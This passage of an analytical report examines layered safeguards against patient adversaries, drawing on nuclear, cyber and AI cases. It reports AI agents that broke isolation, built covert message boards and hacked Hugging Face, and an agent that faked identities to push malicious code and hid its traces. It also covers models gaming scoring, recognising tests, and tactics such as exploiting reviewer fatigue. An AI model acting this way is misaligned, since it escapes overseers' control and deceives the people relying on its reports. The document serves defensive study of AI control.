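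The median also combines attackers with very different reasons to wait. Criminals have become faster. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another, and the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Spies are much slower. The median was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases where North Koreans had obtained IT jobs at foreign companies. The timing model predicts this difference, because a spy's stakes vary more than a criminal's.

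Some intruders stay so long that their victims can't reconstruct what happened. Kutscher describes a back door that went undetected for nearly 400 days, on network devices that can't run the usual monitoring software. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, the records of the break-in may be gone, and they may estimate that it happened more recently than it did.

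A more serious problem is that dwell time can be measured only for intruders who are discovered. Suppose 100 intruders break into various companies. Forty are criminals, and their victims discover them after 10 days. The other 60 are spies, and their victims discover five of them after 400 days and never discover the other 55. The median dwell time among the 45 known cases is 10 days, although most of the intruders are still inside.

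If the defenders get much better at searching and find 50 of the 60 spies, again after 400 days, the median jumps to 400 days. The statistic looks much worse even though the defence has improved, so a rise in the median is hard to interpret. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days to the number of long-lasting intrusions it dealt with that year. More intruders may be hiding successfully, defenders may be catching more of those who hide, or both.

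### One trusted person inside several layers

An insider already has the organisation's trust and doesn't need to spend two years earning it from outside. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected cases for people who guard nuclear sites. They note that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. The FBI had background checks, lie detector tests and investigators who looked for spies. Hanssen was close enough to all of these safeguards to avoid them, and in effect he could see the state of several and act when it was safe. He searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, changed how he met his contacts when he felt at risk, and avoided moves within the FBI that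 would have required a lie detector test. The FBI caught him only after a former Russian intelligence officer sold it a file on him.

In other cases the organisation added layers without considering who was already inside them. In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, officials put more guards around her home, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Some suggested moving the Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of her Sikh guards killed her that October, one of them a long-standing bodyguard and personal favourite. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

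Requiring two people to act together is a common protection against a single disloyal insider. The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and made both men help them steal £26 million. The managers may have been honest, but both layers could fail in the same way because each man would comply to protect his family.

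The clearest example of a day when defences were weaker comes from a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s. Anyone leaving the vault had to walk past an American radiation detector and then a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays, a neighbouring building that made medical isotopes released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff turned it off for the day. Every employee knew this. A thief who chose a Thursday would have had to pass only the less sensitive detector. Bunn reports no theft on a Thursday.

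At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, many layers depended on one group of guards. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through four fences and set off several alarms. They hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs before anyone came to check. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. The layers were weak on most days, and the protesters hadn't waited for a good moment to act.

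Bunn and Sagan tell managers never to rely on a single measure, and think that real defence in depth can make an insider's task very difficult. They also want especially close monitoring of the people who know most about how the protection works. A company that lets an AI write its code, review changes and help run its monitors would have a similar reason to watch that AI closely.

### The AI incidents of 2026

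The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also insiders of a kind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign came on May 12, 2026, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents that should have been working alone began to use this service as a message board, and one of them reached the internet through it two weeks later. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI detected them on July 19, nearly ten weeks after the first note.

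OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other and from the internet, but both kinds of isolation depended on the same package service, which all the agents could reach and which had its own internet connection. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning, filters that block dangerous actions and a system that reviews what an agent is about to do. It had not applied these to the tests, which left them with far fewer safeguards than its public products.

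Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some earlier chances to stop the agents, and adds that training may have accidentally rewarded part of their behaviour. An OpenAI team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents made so many requests that the package service broke down. Staff repaired it and wiped the messages without realising what they were, and the agents had a new board by July 8. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. Three days later, an alert about unusual use of login credentials led OpenAI to the agents.

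OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. Even so, it suggests the missing layer would have helped.

The agents gained nothing. They were trying to pass a hacking test in which some tasks may have been impossible. Most had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got it, and hoped to get around this check.

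A second incident looks like a shorter version of the XZ attack. *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes it. In late July an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

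Jia Tan spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust, whereas all the activity AISI found took place within four days. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the model developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. Its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

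### Patience or persistence?

The agents kept going for a long time, but OpenAI's agents didn't hold back as a patient adversary would. They caused an outage that brought in the security team, and resumed as soon as the service was running again. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' efforts to evade security "seemed fairly myopic" and that they rarely reasoned about hiding from people, though the investigators couldn't rule out stronger cases. AISI likewise says that its agent acted to complete its assigned task, and isn't sure how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

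Most commentators accept this description but disagree about how reassuring it is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the Hugging Face case mainly as a security failure that known methods would have prevented. They are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still "incompetent at hiding their traces" and far from causing serious harm. On this view, companies will get warnings and can improve their safeguards as models become more capable, provided they invest enough.

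*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, agrees that the agents were probably seeking a high score rather than scheming. It considers this less dangerous, partly because such models have little incentive to avoid being caught afterwards and so will probably cause more visible incidents. But it argues that even a somewhat more capable model of the same type might disempower people if that became the surest way to a high score. It also warns that if developers train away only the misbehaviour they notice, the behaviour that remains may be the hardest to detect.

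Others trace the problem to how companies train agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. It expects such training to make models pursue capabilities in general, as well as success at the task they are given. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI blames a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that even this explanation doesn't go far enough, because OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly ordinary.

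The evidence suggests persistence rather than patience in these two incidents, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any current model is patient. An AI that was waiting for a better opportunity would not have flooded a shared service with messages, and would probably not appear in an incident report. The reports also cover only part of what the companies are investigating. OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month, Parekh (2026) quoted an Axios story that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

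### Why known cases can't give a success rate

Someone discovered every attack described here, so the cases are useful for learning how stacks fail. The layers usually shared something, such as a maintainer, a vendor's signature, an administrator's login, a group of guards or a package service. In several cases, the attacker also knew the state of the layers or had changed it.

We can't tell from these cases how often stacks succeed. Suppose one kind of stack faces 40 patient attackers and stops 90% of them, while another faces 4,000 and stops 99.9%. Four attackers get through each, so if investigators later find them all, both stacks produce four case studies, even though the first lets through a hundred times the share of attackers. To tell the stacks apart, we would need to know how many attackers tried and failed, or looked at the defences and gave up, which defenders seldom know.

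The recorded cases also distort the picture of how attacks end. Nobody writes a history of an attack that an ordinary layer stopped on the first day, so stacks look worse than they are and seem to be rescued mostly by luck, as when a slow login, an unfamiliar phone and a file for sale exposed three of these attackers. The cases also leave out attackers who never had such bad luck, which makes stacks look better than they are. We can't tell from the cases which effect is larger.

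AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its test, including those in which nothing had seemed wrong, and found that agents went beyond what the test allowed in 10 of them, or about 8%. This is closer to a real rate than the human cases can provide, because none of them has a known denominator. But the figure applies to a few models under deliberately permissive conditions, and a review can still miss an agent that hides well.

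## Does adding a layer weaken the others?

Y-12's new detection system produced so many false alarms that the guards apparently stopped checking them. The political scientist Scott Sagan had warned eight years earlier that extra security can backfire. After September 11, 2001, experts told Congress that American nuclear sites needed more guards. Sagan (2004) replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might make the sites less secure.

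### How more guards could mean less security

One danger is common-mode failure, in which a fault in one component disables all the others. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but each extra engine could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, each extra guard at a site could be working for the attackers and disable the other safeguards.

Most of the common causes discussed so far, such as a holiday or a shared power supply, come from outside the layers, but an engine fire starts inside one of them. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separates these two kinds of related failure and thinks Sagan's article overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

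Each added layer might contain a flaw that lets the adversary disable the others, so this danger grows with the number of layers. Suppose each layer independently misses 10% of harmful acts and has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that lets the adversary switch off the whole stack. A monitor with administrator rights might have such a flaw. The adversary gets through 1.2% of the time with two layers and 0.40% with three, but 0.41% with four and 0.50% with five. The danger is real, since some of the devices that Volt Typhoon broke into were firewalls, but nobody knows how large it usually is.

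Sagan's next concern is shirking, when people do less because they think others will do the job. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside-down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but it may just have been hard to see.

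Bunn and Sagan describe a clearer case. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force knew he had been writing to a suspected terrorist. Each office thought the other was monitoring his messages, but neither was. The mistake was a misunderstanding rather than laziness, but one office working alone could not have made it.

Protection can also encourage people to take greater risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. Norman compares this to drivers who go faster because they wear seat belts. He adds that the most dedicated workers will defeat any safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. Bunn and Sagan report that nuclear guards in the United States and Russia have turned off intrusion detectors because they were tired of checking false alarms.

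### How steep is the decline?

Sagan used a simple model to show how much harm shirking could do. A guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, and the guards fail independently, a force of *n* guards who are each *e* effective has a total effectiveness of

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

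With two guards, each is 60% effective, and together they stop 84% of attacks. Adding a third lowers this share slightly. With six, each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero, so together they stop no attacks.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the form of the model. Instead of subtracting 15 points for each added guard, he multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. He also tried a model in which a lone guard at a large site is only 10% effective, and each guard becomes 1.2 times as effective with every addition until there are ten.

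| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10% and grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

The best number of guards is two in Sagan's model and five in the model that multiplies by 0.85. In the other two models, ten guards are better than six. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many sites around the world use large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't think six guards are useless. But he stresses that nobody has public data on the true shape of the curve.

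The same arithmetic shows how much a new layer would have to weaken the others to do more harm than good. If two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful acts, adding a third with the same miss rate makes the stack worse only if it raises the miss rate of each existing layer above 32%. With nine existing layers, that threshold falls to 13%. If the new layer misses half of harmful acts, the threshold for a stack of two is 14%. So the most worrying additions are weak layers and those that weaken many others at once.

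Bunn gives further reasons why extra guards might be less effective. Managers may get more guards on duty by making the existing ones work longer hours, which tires them. Hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks and less training, and the cost of employing more guards can keep their pay low. Interviews with guards gave some evidence that all three happened at American nuclear plants after 2001.

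More guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them.

A larger force can also handle a disloyal guard better. A small force may not have enough people to assign two to every critical task. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the site is in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards would probably make little difference. So although adding guards makes an insider more likely, it makes each insider less dangerous. The equivalent for a stack of AI safeguards would be to ensure that no single monitor or administrator could switch off the others.

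Bunn thought only exercises with mock attackers could settle the shape of the curve. Even those exercises may understate shirking, because guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk. Sagan later told a panel at CISAC (2017), a research centre at Stanford, that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

### A simulation of Sagan's argument

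*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2007) simulates all three of Sagan's effects. It starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. Managers hire more guards whenever the public thinks security is too low, but its perception lags about six months behind actual security. Without any of Sagan's effects, hiring closes the gap.

Hiring more guards to reach a security target fails when some guards may be working for the adversary. If managers can supervise only ten guards properly, infiltration becomes more likely as the force grows beyond ten. Security improves at first, then falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which lowers security further, until they exhaust their budget.

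If shirking is the only problem, security improves more slowly as guards are added but still reaches the target eventually. This result assumes that every guard stays at least 55% effective however many there are, so enough hiring always makes up the loss. In Sagan's model, effectiveness can fall to zero, after which hiring more guards cannot help.

Even with the simulation's own figures, adding guards can weaken the force. Ten guards are fully effective, but 12 are only 70% effective, equivalent to 8.4 fully effective guards. The force needs 18 guards before it is stronger than the original ten. A manager who measured the result after adding two guards might reasonably conclude that Sagan was right, but might conclude the opposite after adding eight.

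When managers in the simulation feel safe, they open more risky facilities, which also need guards. This uses up the safety margin, so an insider can do much more damage, but it doesn't make security collapse on its own. The same thing happens whether the attackers start out strong or weak, though it takes longer if they are weak.

Ghaffarzadegan's remedy is to expand the capacity to supervise guards along with their number. In the simulation, this brings security close to the target. But the simulation uses no data from real sites, so it can show only what would happen if Sagan's effects were as strong as Ghaffarzadegan assumed.

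### Layers that get in each other's way

RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) concludes that more layers of security are not always better, because layers can interfere with each other as well as reinforce each other. For example, checkpoint officers look for passengers who seem agitated, but screening can itself make people agitated, which hides the signs the officers are looking for. According to a passage from the study quoted in the magazine Reason, body scanners could also make screeners feel less need for vigilance, so that they concentrate on keeping the queue moving.

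Aviation Week's *RAND Study Takes Issue With Multi-Layered Security Systems* reports that RAND also warned that layered security can bring diminishing returns if nobody fully examines its costs. If three independent layers each miss 10% of harmful acts, the third stops only nine acts in 1,000, yet it may cost as much to run as the first and delay passengers just as long. A later layer can be worth much more against a patient adversary, as the steady fourth layer was in the bad-day example.

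RAND favours lighter screening for trusted travellers. It argues that such a programme can improve security overall even if some attackers join it, provided the government uses the savings to screen everyone else more thoroughly. This is a sensible answer to the cost of layers, but it also gives an opportunity to an adversary willing to spend two years earning trust, as Jia Tan did.

### False alarms and overloaded reviewers

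If any layer in a stack can stop an act, any layer can also stop a harmless one by mistake. Suppose five layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless acts, independently. The share of harmless acts that at least one layer flags is

1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> = 4.9%

A system that handles 100,000 harmless acts a day therefore produces 4,900 false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each would take about 163 hours, or a full day's work for 20 people. Independence makes this worse, because layers that all flagged the same harmless acts would produce only 1,000 false alarms.

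Reviewers can become the weak point of the stack. Suppose they can check 5,000 flagged acts a day and always decide correctly, but any flagged act they don't reach goes ahead. Each layer independently misses 10% of harmful acts. On a busy day, the number of harmless acts rises from 100,000 to 150,000.

| Layers | False alarms on an ordinary day | Harmful acts that get through | False alarms on a busy day | Harmful acts that get through |
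|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,500 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,990 | 1% | 2,985 | 1% |
| 3 | 2,970 | 0.1% | 4,455 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3,940 | 0.01% | 5,911 | 15% |
| 5 | 4,901 | 0.001% | 7,351 | 32% |

On an ordinary day, five layers let through one ten-thousandth as many harmful acts as one layer does. On a busy day, they let through three times as many as one layer does, because the reviewers never reach about a third of the flagged acts. The overload makes every layer's warnings less useful at the same time. A patient adversary would wait for a busy day, which could be predictable, such as the day of a product launch. It might also create one by causing false alarms, as the Provisional IRA did with hoax bombs.

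The defender could hold every flagged act until someone checked it. That would remove the adversary's opportunity, but on a busy day it would delay more than 2,000 harmless acts until the next day, and managers would be under pressure to clear the backlog quickly.

It may be better for reviewers to start with the acts that several layers flag. In this example, at least two of the five layers would flag 99.95% of harmful acts but only about 150 of the 150,000 harmless ones, so reviewers could easily check every act flagged at least twice. This depends heavily on the layers being independent, though. If their misses overlap, or the adversary finds an act that only one layer catches, its attempt goes to the back of the queue.

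Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for a similar trade-off. Claude Code lets the model Claude write and run software on a user's computer. In auto mode, a quick filter checks Claude's riskier actions, and a slower check examines only what the filter flagged. The system blocks an action only if both checks flag it, so they don't form a stack. The second check cut false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions.

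Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the flags. Assume they all go to people who have time to check 1,000 for every 100,000 actions. The quick filter alone would produce about 8,500 false alarms, so the reviewers would reach only 12% of the flags and stop about 11% of harmful actions. Both checks together would produce about 400 false alarms, and the reviewers would stop 83% of harmful actions. Using both would therefore protect much better, despite the higher miss rate.

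### People who approve almost everything

Real reviewers get tired and make mistakes, unlike the ones considered so far. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve actions one at a time, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

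Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of that drop could come from differences between testers, since those who click faster also see more requests. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. And Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new product was safer than the old one. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large.

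Tired human reviewers also added little to the automated layer. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers blocked only six of those. Stacking the two would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4% but kept all the interruptions. A careful reviewer could add much more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A misaligned AI working as a coding agent could exploit this kind of fatigue. It could also tire the user deliberately by asking permission for harmless actions until it reached the 50th request. Auto mode's rate of blocking didn't change with the length of the session, so the AI would gain nothing from this tactic there.

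People seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Many also avoid the requests, much as Norman would predict. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed the permission system or turned off its prompts for certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

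Anthropic's study didn't test whether people check less carefully when they know an automated layer is also checking. That would be what Sagan calls shirking, and it could become more common as automated layers improve.

### Do automated layers shirk?

A software filter gives the same output whether or not another filter comes after it, but the people who set it up might make it less strict because they are relying on the others. If three teams each run a filter that misses 5% of harmful acts, and each lets its miss rate rise to 10% because the other two are there, the joint miss rate rises eightfold, from 0.0125% to 0.1%.

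Automated layers can also interfere with each other through what happens after one flags an action. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the experiment, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands and the human testers missed 86%, so this switch would have replaced the better layer with the worse one. A user who has just seen several blocks may be more alert than the testers were, but this is worth measuring.

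Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, uses a different fallback. When its filters flag a request about a subject such as hacking or biology, a less capable model answers instead. False alarms create no work for reviewers, but users get the less capable model's answers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the safeguards lowered the score of the next version, Fable 5.1, by 5.1 points on a coding benchmark that contained no hacking tasks.

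According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 worked against the fallback model, which takes over after a block. The fallback may be the weak point, or the filters may have sent most of the attacks there. Either way, a developer should test all the layers together, including the fallback.

### Taking more risk behind more layers

Safeguards also affect which models a developer is willing to release. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone because it judged the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5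 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned in July with an added filter, after a way around its safeguards had prompted US export controls.

This isn't necessarily overcompensation. Safeguards exist partly to make useful things safe enough to do, and a developer overcompensates only if it takes on more risk than the safeguards remove. If new layers cut the joint miss rate to a hundredth, but public release brings a thousand times as many attempts, ten times as many attempts will succeed. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed for this calculation for Fable 5. A developer that estimated the joint miss rate by multiplying averages could easily accept too much risk, as the bad-day example showed.

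The comparison is easier for auto mode, which Anthropic promotes partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption. In the experiment, people missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Auto mode therefore lets fewer through in total unless the extra freedom leads Claude to attempt more than eight times as many. An increase that large seems unlikely for today's accidental mistakes, but a patient adversary might act only when nobody was watching.

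Developers sometimes delay work until their safeguards improve. The eWeek article *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, after one of its models got into outside systems. The pause reduced risk in the meantime. But if OpenAI resumes the run because it has added layers, the run's safety will depend on whether those layers are as strong as the company thinks.

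## Can tests show that a stack holds against an adversary that waits?

Developers judge the strength of their layers mostly by testing them. A tester sends harmful acts, or harmless stand-ins for them, at the safeguards and counts how many get through. The result is an average over the methods and moments the tester chose. But to know how the stack would do against a patient adversary, the developer needs the joint miss rate for the method and moment the adversary would choose.

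### What a clean result rules out

In the bad-day example, all the layers weaken together on one day in fifty. If bad days come at random, a ten-day test has an 82% chance of missing them all (0.98<sup>10</sup>). A test must run for 149 days to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the bad days are holidays, a test may be more likely to miss them, because the testers will probably be away too.

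Testers can spread their attempts over random moments instead. If the average joint miss rate is *m*, the chance that the stack stops all of *n* independent attempts is

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A stack with an average joint miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of stopping all of 300 random attempts. A tester who sees this result can therefore be 95% confident that the stack's average joint miss rate is below about 1%.

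A stack can have a low average joint miss rate and still miss every attack at its worst moments. For example, a stack that misses every attack 1% of the time and none the rest of the time has an average joint miss rate of 1%. An adversary that could recognise when those misses happen would always succeed.

The stack in the bad-day example has a 26% chance of stopping all 300 test attempts, even though an adversary that waits for a bad day gets through 21.6% of the time. Only about six of the 300 attempts would fall on bad days. Even if the tester knew which six they were and the stack stopped them all, the test would show only that the stack's miss rate on bad days was probably below 39%.

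A tester who knows which days are bad can test on one of them and needs only 13 attempts for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with about 670 attempts at random moments.

All these figures assume that the attempts differ enough to count separately. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same act, sending it that act 300 times counts as only one attempt.

Sample sizes also help explain why developers multiply miss rates. A few hundred attempts are enough to measure a single layer's miss rate of 6.1%. Three such rates multiply to 0.023%, and confirming that figure by testing the whole stack would take about 13,000 attempts without a miss. A stack with a lower predicted miss rate would take even more attempts to check.

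### How nuclear sites test themselves

Nuclear security has a longer history of such tests. As Bunn described the American system in 2004, regulators first define a "design basis threat", which specifies the number and capabilities of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. A guard force that would reliably beat three well-armed attackers might easily lose to ten, so a site's "effectiveness" means little without a specified threat.

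The defined threat is larger for nuclear weapons sites than for power plants, and some lower-risk sites have none. Its size is partly a political choice, because preparing for a bigger attack costs operators more. The NRC raised it for power plants in April 2003. The details are secret, but the new threat was reportedly far smaller than the four teams of four or five men who attacked on September 11, 2001. A plant could therefore pass its tests without being ready for an attack that large.

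Sites then test their defences in two ways, one of which is computer modelling. A common program called ASSESS simulates battles between attackers and guards, using data from past fights between small military units. It predicts that more guards are better, but it doesn't explicitly model effects such as shirking.

The other is the mock attack, in which people try to break into the site using a more realistic version of laser-tag weapons. Bunn thinks these exercises have been enormously valuable for finding weaknesses. A mock attacker, like any intelligent attacker, may think of something the defence's designers did not.

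But the defenders know when the exercise is taking place, so they are likely to be rested, alert and fully staffed. The exercise therefore tests the stack near its best and doesn't show how it would perform at its weakest, which is when a patient adversary would act. At the Russian institute that turned off a radiation detector every Thursday, both detectors would have been working during a mock theft on a Wednesday.

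Bunn says people from outside the guard force should design the exercises used to study how guards behave, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Someone defining the threat for an AI stack could also specify how long the adversary can wait, which the nuclear definition, as Bunn describes it, leaves out.

### Letting the player decline

AI developers run a similar exercise called a control evaluation. A red team, which can be a model or a group of people, plays the adversary and tries to get a harmful act past the safeguards. The red team follows a set of rules or instructions called its policy. One of the most important rules determines whether it may decline to act.

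In a simple example, a player works through a series of tasks and can make one harmful attempt. On 95% of the tasks, the safeguards miss 1% of attempts. On the other 5%, they miss half. The player can recognise the weak tasks, so it waits for one. If none has appeared by the last task, it makes its attempt then.

| Tasks the player may see | Chance that its attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% |
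| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 46% |
| 100 | 50% |

The safeguards are the same in every row, but a developer who made the player act on its first task would report a miss rate of 3.5%, and one who let it see 100 tasks would report 50%.

How developers count successes also matters. With no limit on attempts, a player that must try every task succeeds on 3.5% of them, while one that tries only the weak ones succeeds on 2.5% of all tasks. The choosier player looks less dangerous by this measure, even though each of its attempts is more than 14 times as likely to work. A better measure for a patient adversary is the chance that it succeeds before the safeguards first catch it.

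A player that may decline is still a poor substitute for a patient adversary if it can't recognise a weak task. The developer would then get a low miss rate because the player lacked information that a real adversary might have. The developer can address this by telling the player which layers are down. A misaligned model could also play badly on purpose, which is a good reason to use human red teams as well.

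### When the model recognises a test

A guard who knows about an exercise can behave well just for that day. An AI may likewise be able to behave well whenever it recognises a test, which would let it choose when to act even if it knows nothing about the state of the safeguards.

The newest evidence from a developer is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found recognising a test had shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

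To get these figures, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal signs of recognition were connected to something the model did.

The model might have become more careful because it suspected a test, or less careful because it thought nothing real was at stake, so 43% is not the share of cases in which it would have misbehaved if it had thought they were real. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Without that, a reader can't tell how much to discount the model's good results.

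One outside experiment measured the size of the effect, though only in a single case. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

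peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments, so the effect may usually be smaller.

The rest of peralice's results support the same conclusion. Across a benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to be flawed, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, much of Fable 5.2's apparent improvement in honesty came from recognising which tasks were traps.

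These results show that the average rate of misbehaviour measured in tests can be several times too low for a model that recognises the tests. They don't show that any model is a patient adversary, because cheating for a better score is very different from waiting months to do serious harm.

Developers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same tasks with and without signs that they are tests, and publishing the difference. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, and cheema suggests this as the ideal goal, since recognising a test would then do no harm, although a patient adversary would also try to look consistent.

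Realistic tests also have some deterrent value. If nine in ten apparent openings were tests that an AI couldn't tell from real openings, an attempt would succeed at most one time in ten. This protection weakens as the AI gets better at recognising tests.

Training can make tests less informative if developers use the results to decide what to train. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests they report. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly capable AI systems might try to undermine human control.

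Evidence from outside planned tests has already changed one company's risk assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Testing for the worst moment

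Testers can get closer to the miss rate that a patient adversary would face in several ways. The first is to score the whole stack, because Yang's measurements showed that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds. The stack includes people and procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on these as on the model, for example on whether a company's monitors cover every place where it uses the model and on how staff respond to a warning.

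Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, says that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, avoids this limitation in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by assessing companies instead of single models. It plans to repeat the assessment on a schedule that doesn't depend on model releases.

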